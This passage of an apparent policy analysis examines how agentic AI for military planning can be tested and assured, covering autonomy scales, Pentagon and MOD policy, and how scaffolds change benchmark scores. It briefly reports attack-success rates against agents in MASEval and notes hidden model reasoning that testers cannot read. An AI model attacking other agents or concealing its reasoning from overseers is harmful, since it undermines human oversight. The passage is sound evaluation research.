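
The two governments have responded differently to the same shortage of test methods. The Pentagon left generative AI out of its manual until it has suitable test procedures. The MOD included it, but admitted in a cover note that the policy was in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A British programme therefore has to test its reassignment assistant across the operating envelope, but its team may not yet know how to do so.

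In January 2026 the MOD still called JSP 936 its principal policy framework for AI, and each of the MOD's component organisations had named an officer responsible for applying it. The policy commits the MOD to a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook in early 2026 to support the policy.

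The ministry's general plans for testing could make assurance cases harder to maintain. MOD's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, last updated on 30 January 2026, sets out a direction but no detailed requirements for AI. The ministry wants testing to continue throughout a system's life, in simulation, on ranges and in the field, rather than serve only as a separate step before acceptance. It considers realistic live testing of highly integrated, adaptive systems within the UK neither practical nor affordable. It also expects that some software may need updates within minutes or hours, and a team of experts could hardly rewrite an assurance case by hand that quickly.

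The MOD wants to standardise data rules and the connections between simulations. This would let programmes share test equipment and results while keeping their own scenarios and thresholds.

NATO plays a limited part in these British documents. The MOD aligns its list of simulation standards with NATO's so that allies can connect their simulators. JSP 936 also quotes NATO's definition of autonomy, which is roughly the ability to respond to uncertain situations by independently choosing among courses of action to reach a goal. NATO describes autonomy as a matter of degree, from fully manual to fully autonomous. With this definition, two allies could describe their reassignment assistants in the same words, but they would still have to agree on how to test them. The MOD considers it vital that NATO members take a common approach to AI.

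### The step from evidence to claim

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods can support assurance cases for agentic systems in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mostly from Western defence ministries, test agencies and advisory bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what was examined, at which stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists in July and August 2026.

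The team identified the assumptions each method makes about the system under test, counting only those that the method's description stated or directly implied. They found eight, in four groups. Three are about whether testers can describe the system well enough in advance, and three are about whether results hold over repeated runs and over time. The other two, each in its own group, are that tests of the parts remain valid for the whole and that a human operator can effectively control the system. The team concluded that agentic systems weaken all eight.

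Their thesis is that the weak link in an assurance case is the argument from evidence to claim. A programme can have a sensible claim and sound test data, and still have no good reason to think that the data support the claim. This is easy to overlook because a thick test report next to a clear claim looks like assurance, whereas a claim without evidence is obviously unsupported. In the fuel example, both success rates could be correct even if months of notes had changed the assistant into a system that nobody had tested.

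The authors find that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but could support ten narrower claims if they mature. Three of these concern the description of the system: a bounded mission, correctness judged over the whole trajectory, and limits that software enforces while the system runs. Three more concern the system's stability, and four concern systems made of several agents. In the example, the limits of forty units and day-old fuel figures help to define a bounded mission. If the scaffold also blocked any proposal based on an older figure, the team would have an enforced limit that it could test directly.

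They make no such claims about human supervision, because the evidence would have to come from studies of people, which their review did not cover. They suggest that each doubt that no test can settle should have a named owner, and that the evidence should have an expiry date. A commander would then have to renew the decision to field the system.

Their review is a preprint, released without waiting for a journal's review. It relies on public documents, so it may miss solutions from classified programmes and useful practices that experienced testers haven't written down. They chose their interviewees through personal contacts. The most important limitation is that they mostly inferred the strain on test methods from the properties of agents and ran no experiments of their own. They give good reasons to demand an explicit argument for each system, but they don't measure how often a tested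 agent behaves differently in service, so the review can't show how much a common benchmark would mislead a buyer.

### What separate cases cost

In its September guidebook, DoD warns that tailored assurance cases take a lot of time and resources, become intricate for complex systems, and make overall confidence hard to calculate. The fuel claim needed 5,000 simulated runs and a five-day exercise, and it is only one part of the case for the reassignment assistant. When the seller replaces the model, the team has to reconsider every argument that relied on the old one.

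Separate assurance arguments also need reviewers with scarce expertise. To judge the fuel argument, a reviewer has to know how divisions move, how to read the statistics and how a language model uses its memory. The Pentagon's AI office had already found that its testers had too little experience with AI. MOD had no set competency profiles for any of its AI-specific roles when it issued JSP 936. With few qualified reviewers, a well-written but weak argument could pass. The risk is greater if the programme staff who want to field the system also write the case, because they have little incentive to look hard for defeaters.

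Templates can reduce the work. The Pentagon's guidebook points to ready-made patterns for autonomous systems, a method for those that use machine learning, and a NASA tool for recording and managing assurance cases. A second division could reuse the structure of the fuel argument, but it would still have to check that its own feeds, roads and units resemble those in the tests. A team in a hurry might copy the conclusion without making that check.

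The hardest drawback to avoid is that separate test plans make systems difficult to compare. Two bidders could each make a sound case for a different fuel claim, and the division buying the system would again have no way to rank them. It could create a common test for this one purchase by requiring both bidders to prove the same claim in the same scenarios, with the same program checking the fuel. But a second division with a different mission would write a different claim, and the two divisions still could not compare their results.

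## The case for fielding early and the case for holding back

Evidence like that for the reassignment assistant's fuel claim takes time to collect. While the team gathers it, the division plans its moves by hand, and the seller may release a better model. Some officials therefore want the division to start using the assistant now and find its faults that way. Critics reply that some faults will kill people before anyone finds them.

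### The argument for speed

The Pentagon's leaders favour speed. In the Department of War's (2026) January AI strategy, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people intend. Hegseth gives no estimate of either risk.

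Hegseth also directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries with sellers so that the newest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release. Headquarters are not all required to switch, but the ability to deploy a model within 30 days is a primary criterion for buying it, and a two-month test does not fit that schedule.

Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with authorisations to operate, contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI-enabled systems is department policy, so the board could apparently waive it. Section 1533 is statute, so the board could not waive it, but the framework it requires is not due until June 2027.

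The strategy includes a way to learn whether systems work. Units are to try them in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The AI office sets the criteria for these experiments and measures how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Those measurements will largely determine which systems keep their funding.

One reason to field early is that models age quickly, and a long test may outlast the model being tested. Another is that laboratory tests can miss what matters in use. In his May testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), described how the Pentagon learned this from Project Maven. The project began in 2017 as an attempt to have AI search drone video for threats, because analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching it. The idea was right, but better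 image recognition alone did not help enough, because the analysts were still switching between eight unconnected screens and PowerPoint slides. Once the Maven team recognised this, it sent engineers to work beside the military users, study how they worked and build tools to suit. Even a carefully built benchmark of labelled images would not have revealed the problem.

The third reason is that delay can lead to deaths. Tired officers without an assistant also misread fuel figures, and a headquarters that plans too slowly may leave a unit exposed. Stanley cited the war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, as evidence of what AI can contribute. He said that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and that the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. He concluded that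 the approach had been shown to work and that the question now was how to extend it to three million users.

His figures do not support that conclusion because they measure only speed and volume. A system that proposed wrong targets faster would produce the same figures. Stanley gave no error rate, no count of civilians harmed and no comparison with a staff working without the software.

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new command for autonomous and robotic systems by October 2027, has a more explicit rule about evidence. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, told industry in a letter of 19 October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop, MeriTalk reported. They gave no date for the start of operational testing. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt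 Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes their assurance that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth drew from Ukraine the lesson that no single type of drone wins wars and that armed forces need a system built to adapt.

Agincourt mainly concerns drones and other robots, but its rule could apply equally to a reassignment assistant. If a system has to succeed in an exercise before it goes to war, the exercise is effectively a prior test, but there is no prior test if a commander can take the system straight into combat. West also directs the Defense Innovation Unit, which asked industry for the MYSTIC DEPOT harness, so he evidently sees no contradiction between common tests and rapid fielding.

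### The argument for waiting

Amos Toh and Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, want military AI tested before it is fielded. They accept that AI may help armed forces, for example by forecasting repairs. But *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) collects cases in which military AI did much worse in realistic conditions than its developers had led people to expect.

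According to a 2024 Bloomberg report, Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in snow, while soldiers did so 84 per cent of the time. In a 2021 test, an Air Force target-recognition system detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time because the test footage came from a different angle than the training footage.

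These were image-recognition programs, and newer software may do better. The figures show how far performance can fall when the weather or the camera angle changes, but they are weak evidence of how well a language model reads a status report in late 2026. The Air Force found its problem in a test, where the mistakes hurt nobody.

The risk of irreversible harm is the simplest reason to wait. Toh and Ayoub describe SKYNET, an American intelligence program that searched phone records in Pakistan for terrorism suspects. It flagged a journalist as a member of al-Qaeda because his reporting took him to places where militants were active, and the US government put him on a watch list. If a similar error led to a strike, officials could not undo it as they can a watch-list entry.

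Combat also leaves poor records of what the software got wrong. The people who could explain a mistake may be dead or on the other side of the front. Toh and Ayoub cite press investigations reporting that some Israeli analysts accepted without corroboration the recommendations of Lavender, a system used in Gaza to score people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military says its analysts verify such intelligence against other sources. If an analyst did not check a recommendation, there is no independent judgement to compare with it, so no error is recorded. Toh and Ayoub also point out that the Pentagon's procedure for investigating civilian harm does not address the role of AI in the decision. An investigation could therefore establish that a strike hit the wrong house without explaining why the house was listed as a target.

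Another argument for holding back is that nobody should give an important role to a system whose behaviour they cannot characterise. If even the developers struggle to explain an autonomous system's outputs, a good record in one place is a weak reason to trust it in another. Peter Asaro, a spokesperson for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, says in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) that people may also use a system in ways its makers did not intend. For example, a division might buy the reassignment assistant as an adviser, and within a month its staff might be copying the proposals straight into orders.

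Toh and Ayoub want more live testing, a larger independent test office, and for Congress to identify the kinds of autonomous weapon it should prohibit, but they do not call for a general halt. They would allow safeguards for high-impact uses of AI to be waived for specific and serious national security reasons, for at most a year and with a plan for meeting the rules. By allowing waivers, they accept part of the argument for speed, which is that waiting can sometimes be worse than going ahead. They do not say how good a test result has to be before a system may go into service.

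One of their cases could support either side. In a Navy exercise off California, drone boats from one company, running another company's software, had trouble coordinating and manoeuvring, and the Navy stopped work to review safety. The software company, Anduril, says it later fixed the problem. Supporters of Agincourt can say the exercise worked as intended, because it revealed a fault that the developers' own checks had missed. Toh and Ayoub can agree, and add that this is why such exercises should take place before the systems are used in war.

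### Fewer people to judge the evidence

Both approaches need independent testers, whether to judge tests before fielding or reports from the field afterwards. In the United States, much of this responsibility falls to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Hegseth cut sharply in May 2025.

The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered a reduction to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and an end to contractor support within seven days. It cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, not required by law, that slowed the delivery of systems to the forces. It projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

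Counts of the testing office's earlier staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. A defence official counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian positions, according to tables in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

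The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. GAO identified this risk but did not confirm a case of it. The services' own agencies still run the tests, so the cut weakens scrutiny of testing more than the capacity to test.

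The Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes receive the least scrutiny. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to deliver equipment sooner, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog* (2026). Staff feared that the services could choose this route to avoid testing that the law otherwise requires. The office also closed two directorates, one of which had handled policy and emerging technologies, although it set up new units for cyber and space.

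Outsiders can now see fewer of the results, too. In August, the office removed its annual reports, including old ones, from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. That danger is plausible, but the public also used them to check claims about weapons.

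The Pentagon has also placed its AI office under the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. This official sets policy for developmental testing, receives the AI office's monthly figures on speed of deployment, and runs the board that can waive rules. The arrangement may settle disputes quickly. It also makes one person responsible for both the quality of early testing and the removal of whatever slows deployment.

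Project Agincourt raises a similar problem. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names one task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. The Senate committee's defence bill would create a robotics command with its own authority for operational tests. The Legal 500 reported in November that the Democrats, who were about to take control of both chambers of Congress, had promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

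GAO's earlier audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), which covered weapons in general rather than AI, gives a more useful account of why testing is slow. It compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated short cycles, using digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which make up most of the spending, largely did not.

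GAO agrees with Hegseth that testing often does little to speed up delivery. Air Force officials told the auditors that programmes had traditionally received test findings only after the final report was signed, so engineers started fixing faults later than they could have. But GAO also found that programmes blame testing for delays that began with their own unrealistic plans, which the tests exposed. It made 13 recommendations, mostly to involve testers and users sooner. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements, too late for GAO to assess the effect. The audit supports his complaint about slow testing, but its remedy depends on testers joining early, and the central test office now has fewer of them.

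### When use can replace a prior test

Suppose that testing an office agent would take 60 days, and that the agent saves its users two hours a day. They would lose 120 hours by waiting for the test. Suppose also that the agent has faults that waste half an hour a day, and that the users would find and fix them within ten days. The faults would then waste at most five hours, so the users should get the agent now, without waiting for the test.

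In general, fielding a system early is worthwhile if *b* × *T* is larger than *h* × *L*, where *b* is the system's benefit per day, *T* is the length of the test in days, *h* is the daily harm from faults the test would have found, and *L* is the number of days until users find and fix them. Arguments for fielding early are mostly about *b* and *T*, and arguments for holding back are about *h* and *L*. The formula assumes that harm accumulates gradually and that people can weigh it against the benefit. That assumption is reasonable for wasted hours but doubtful for deaths.

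For some mistakes, *L* has no limit. If the reassignment assistant sends a company down a road with a broken bridge, the division will know within hours. But if the assistant sends away the only reserve at the river crossing and the enemy happens not to attack, the staff will count the move as a success and be more willing to approve the next one like it. They will also never hear about a good move the assistant failed to propose.

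Rare faults take a long time to find even if the staff notice every mistake. After *n* independent uses without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show that fewer than one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, the division needs about 3,000 proposals without a dangerous one, which takes 150 days at twenty proposals a day.

The Pentagon's timetable makes this harder. If the seller replaces the model every three months, the division gets about 1,800 proposals from each version before it has to start again, unless someone can show that the old record applies to the new model. Rapid replacement makes a long test before fielding less useful, but it also makes learning from use less reliable.

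The office agents on GenAI.mil had averaged about eleven sessions each by mid-April. Eleven sessions without a fault are compatible with a failure rate of about 24 per cent, so the platform's million sessions provide very little evidence about any particular agent's reliability. Hegseth's measure of usage doesn't show that an agent is reliable either, because people may keep using an agent whose mistakes they haven't noticed.

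A division can get some of the benefits of real use without the danger by running the assistant in the background. The assistant receives the live reports and makes proposals, but the planners write their own orders without seeing them. Testers then compare the proposals with the orders. This exposes the assistant to the gaps and old figures in the actual feeds, which a laboratory might not reproduce. It does not settle which of two different plans was better. It also does not show how officers will react once they see the proposals, though an exercise can help with that.

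Learning from a system's use can replace testing it beforehand if mistakes are easy to undo, somebody will notice them soon, and the same version stays in service long enough to build up a record. Somebody must also have the authority to switch the system off, a condition that is easy to forget once a headquarters depends on the system.

### Where a ban on untested use should stop

A rule against fielding untested systems is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as tested. If testers must have tried every condition, no agentic system will ever pass. According to the Pentagon's own guidebook, comprehensive testing is not feasible for many AI components. If every new model makes the system untested again, a division that gets frequent updates could never use its assistant. And if only evidence from real operations counts, the rule prevents anyone from collecting it.

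American policy on autonomous weapons has the same weakness. Toh and Ayoub object that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required testing to "ensure" that systems were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence" and does not specify how to reach it. The new wording is vague, as they say, but the old wording was no easier to satisfy, because no finite number of trials can ensure anything about a system in war. A usable rule would state, before testing starts, the claim to be tested, the required result and the official who decides. It would also set a deadline for the decision, so that a programme could not delay a useful system indefinitely by asking for one more trial.

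A ban also has to specify which systems it covers. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider that about 40 militaries have had autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The Phalanx gun on warships can shoot down incoming missiles without a human choosing each target. Some missiles find a radar by themselves after launch, without supervision. Horowitz thinks such weapons are generally more accurate than earlier ones. A ban on all autonomy in weapons would remove them too and might increase the harm to civilians.

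A narrower ban could use the definition that Undark quotes from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This ban would not cover systems that only advise, however strongly they influence the decision, so it would exclude Agent Network, which gives commanders options. It would also exclude the reassignment assistant, even the version that acts unless someone stops it, because the assistant moves trucks and does not apply force. Yet in summarizing the interview, Schneider sees the real risk less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much.

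It makes more sense to decide case by case how much evidence to require before fielding, based on the consequences of a mistake. The rule might look like this for the invented assistant and two related tasks.

| Task | A typical mistake | Can the staff undo it? | What should come before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an after-action report | A wrong figure, which the author can correct | Yes, at little cost | A security check and a short trial |
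| Proposing a move, with an officer writing the order | A fuel figure that is two days old | Yes, until the order goes out | Several weeks in the background on the division's own reports |
| Sending the order unless an officer stops it | The only reserve leaves the river crossing | Only if somebody notices in time | A bench test and an exercise, with the required results fixed beforehand |
| Proposing a target for a strike | The wrong building | No, once the strike has happened | The same, with independent judges and trials in which officers must catch planted errors |

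In an emergency, a commander might reasonably accept less than the table requires. This would be an exception with a named owner and an end date, much like the waivers Toh and Ayoub would allow.

Which row applies depends on how an agent is used, not on the name of the platform. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon classes as an enterprise project, has agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. A lawyer who uses one to find a passage in a manual can check the page, but if an officer with ten minutes to decide asks it whether a particular building is a lawful target, the officer is using an office tool to make a decision about force.

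## Can one scale cover different autonomy, supervision and tools?

If the evidence needed for a system depends on how people use it, testers need a way to describe that use. A single scale of autonomy would be the simplest way, because a buyer could look up a system's level, run the tests for that level, and compare the results with those of other systems at the same level. Engineers have written such scales since the 1970s, but the scales measure different things, so a system can rank high on one and low on another.

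### What the existing scales measure

Sheridan and Verplank drew up one of the earliest scales, with ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the human. The three versions of the reassignment assistant fall at levels 4, 5 and 6. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out.

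In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined this approach by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. All three versions of the assistant gather and analyse status reports automatically, so a two-day-old fuel figure can mislead any of them. They differ only in who makes the final choice and who sends the order. A tester who knew only that the assistant was at level 5 might examine the approval screen closely and overlook the status feeds.

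The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took another approach with ALFUS, a framework for unmanned vehicles. It rates a vehicle on the difficulty of its mission and environment, and on its independence from humans. This would distinguish an assistant that plans for six units in clear weather from one that plans for sixty under jamming, even if both have the same supervision. Averaging the three ratings into one number loses that distinction.

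Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once activated. An operator-supervised weapon can do this too, but an operator watches and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the version in force before 2023 required a demanding senior review of any proposed autonomous weapon that didn't qualify for an exemption, as cyber weapons did.

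The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how its owner uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. The company has marketed them as able to carry out a mission while an operator only supervises, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The boundaries between categories are also vague. If an operator selects a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether drones that hunt them down one by one still count as semi-autonomous.

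A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The deadline passed in September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. Just Security recommended that the update also cover AI agents that plan and propose courses of action, because their place in the present categories is unclear. The question is becoming more urgent because, in its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. However, an official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

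Recent schemes deal with software agents directly. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

- **L1, operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
- **L3, consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for advice.
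- **L4, approver:** the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action.
- **L5, observer:** the user can read the logs and shut everything down, but cannot otherwise intervene.

They regard the level as a design decision, so a developer could build the same capable model into an agent at any of the five levels.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer a profile of four properties to a single scale. They rate *autonomy* from A.0 to A.5, on a scale adapted from the one for self-driving cars. *Efficacy*, rated from E.0 to E.5, combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. *Goal complexity* is low for an agent that pursues one goal directly, and higher for one that has to balance and sequence many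 subgoals. *Generality* is the breadth of an agent's tasks.

Scales can use the same term for different things, which can mislead a buyer who compares them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one where a "consultant" is a level 2 AI that helps when a human calls on it, and another where the "consultant" is the human user of a level 3 AI.

### The three assistants on two scales

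Placing the reassignment assistant takes some judgement, but a reasonable reading of the two agent schemes gives this result.

| Version | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises only | L1 | A.3 | E.3 |
| Acts after approval | L4 | A.3 | E.3 |
| Acts unless stopped | Between L4 and L5 | A.4 | E.3 |

The schemes differ most on the step from advice to approval. That step is a jump of three levels on Feng's scale, because an officer who used to write the orders now only signs them. The level on the A scale stays the same, because both versions do most of the work alone and depend on the officer for the critical decision. A buyer who used only the A scale might give both versions the same tests and never check whether officers approve bad orders, while one who used only Feng's might pay to test the identical proposals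 twice.

The version that acts unless stopped does not fit Feng's scale well. Unlike an L4 agent, it does not wait for the user's answer before a consequential action. But the officer can stop a single order, whereas the user of an L5 agent can only shut down everything.

All three versions have the same efficacy because the assistant always acts on the physical world through the soldiers who drive the trucks. This is hard to accept, since permission to send orders clearly gives the assistant more power. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves stress the difference between an AI that recommends trades and one that makes them.

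Feng and colleagues suggest determining an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen pass rate, a user helps a little more in each round until it reaches that rate, and the least help it needs indicates its level. The advising version's level depends on how the task is defined. The assistant may need no help to produce a feasible proposal, which makes it L5 on that task, but if the task is to get the engineer company to the airfield, it achieves nothing until an officer writes the order, which makes it L1.

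### What a single level hides

Suppose two divisions use the version that acts unless stopped. In one, the assistant can move only supply trucks in the rear, the officer has an hour to object, and a radio call brings the trucks back. In the other, it can move any unit, including the only reserve, and the officer has two minutes. Once the reserve has left the river crossing, it cannot return before an attack. Both assistants have the same level on every scale above that measures supervision, but a fault that would waste some fuel in the first division could make the second lose a battle.

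To tell these cases apart, a tester has to know what the assistant has permission to do, what its tools can affect, whether anyone can reverse its actions and how long people have to intervene. Feng and colleagues deliberately separate autonomy from access to tools. An agent that may run for months without supervision is highly autonomous, but it is almost harmless if it can only use a calculator. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise defines five levels of autonomy independently of permissions. At level A3, an agent acts by itself within the limits of its authority, which might cover one truck or a whole division. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their efficacy ratings could usefully include speed and reversibility.

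A lower autonomy level can also make an agent seem safer than it is. Suppose an L5 agent can do something dangerous alone, while an L4 agent fails at it without approval. Feng and colleagues point out that the two carry similar risks if one simple approval is enough for the L4 agent to succeed.

An autonomy level can also become out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, because it might change when the agent asks for approval. Richard and colleagues warn that agents may choose their sources and tools while running, and that more agents may join a system after certification. A division could therefore change what its assistant can access without changing the supervision setting.

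### The scaffold changes the score

Two systems with the same level and the same model could still get very different test scores because of their scaffolds. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

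ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls both set-ups harnesses, but much of the difference between them is in what this reference calls the scaffold. With the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in its visible notes and carries these forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management. It also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so the model can build on earlier work.

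The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does before it acts. ARC Prize's full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, the scaffold accounts for a 36-point difference in score, and the better result cost about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

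OpenAI had already explained the mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in the set-up that gives its model a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra show that the effect is real.

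ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter lets each model use the features its maker designed for it. A division buying an assistant needs a score for the configuration it will field, which may differ from both test setups. It should also find out how much a tester can see, because the Provider Adapter preserves model reasoning that even ARC Prize could not read.

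Puzzle games with fixed rules are very different from military planning, and Astra is a single model. Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the scaffold more systematically in *MASEval*. They ran three models in each of three software frameworks for building agents, on two kinds of task from each of three benchmarks. The tasks included booking travel, negotiating and resisting attacks by another agent. They held the tools, the arrangement of agents and the scoring constant, but left each framework's built-in prompts, way of presenting tools and error handling in place.

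Scores differed by an average of 14.2 percentage points between the best and worst model in the same framework, and by 12.4 points between the best and worst framework for the same model. The choice of framework made a bigger difference than the choice of model in two of the six kinds of task. In one travel test, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.4 with the smolagents framework and 59.5 with LlamaIndex. It was the best of the three models with smolagents and the worst with LlamaIndex, so a buyer who tested all three with only one framework could pick the wrong model for the other.

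The framework also affected security. In another travel test, attacks on Gemini 3.0 Flash succeeded about 40 per cent of the time with the LangGraph framework and about 6 per cent with LlamaIndex.

Emde and colleagues chose models of similar price and ability, and expect that the choice of model would have mattered more across a wider range. They warn that such tests are noisy, so the averages are more reliable than any single difference in scores. Their results are good evidence that a score for a model alone does not measure the performance of an agent built on it, but they do not show how much scaffolds matter for the newest models or for military tasks.

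### Too many combinations to test

If the scaffold, tools and supervision all matter, a tester might want to try every configuration. Suppose the team varies ten factors of the reassignment assistant: the model, scaffold, prompt, tools, permissions, memory, supervision, number of delegated agents, number of units and state of the feeds. Three settings for each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. At 5,000 runs per combination, as for the fuel claim, testing them all would take almost 300 million runs.

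A *covering array* makes the list much shorter. In a pairwise array, every setting of one factor appears at least once with every setting of every other factor. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of settings, so there are 405 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one per pair. Nine tests would be enough if no two covered the same combination, but with ten factors some repetition is unavoidable, and the best arrays need about 14 tests.

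For example, three factors with two settings each have eight possible combinations, but four tests can cover every pair of settings from any two factors.

| Test | Memory | Feeds | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | All working | Acts after approval |
| 2 | Empty | A third down | Acts unless stopped |
| 3 | Months of notes | All working | Acts unless stopped |
| 4 | Months of notes | A third down | Acts after approval |

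Test 4 can reveal bad proposals caused by old notes and failing feeds together. But no test combines both with the version that acts unless stopped, which may well be the most dangerous combination.

Leaving a combination of settings untested is safe only if faults come from interactions of a few factors. This premise comes from conventional software, where engineers traced past failures and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger most of them. It is unproven for agentic systems. One failure that Emde and colleagues found depended on at least three factors: the framework, the model and the benchmark's limit on questions to the user. The smolagents framework forced the model to call a tool at every step, and GPT-5-mini responded by repeatedly asking the user for clarification. The benchmark allowed only five questions, and GPT-5-mini misread the resulting error message and retried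 up to 23 times. A pairwise array, which tests every pair of settings, would have combined this model with this framework, but not necessarily in a task with the limit on questions.

Testers can use a larger array to test for interactions among three factors. The ten factors have 3,240 three-way combinations and each test covers 120, so the array needs at least 27 tests and in practice more. That many tests is still feasible, but nobody knows whether testing three-factor interactions is enough for an agent that chooses its own sources and whose early steps change its later ones. The agent may also create conditions that are not on the tester's list.

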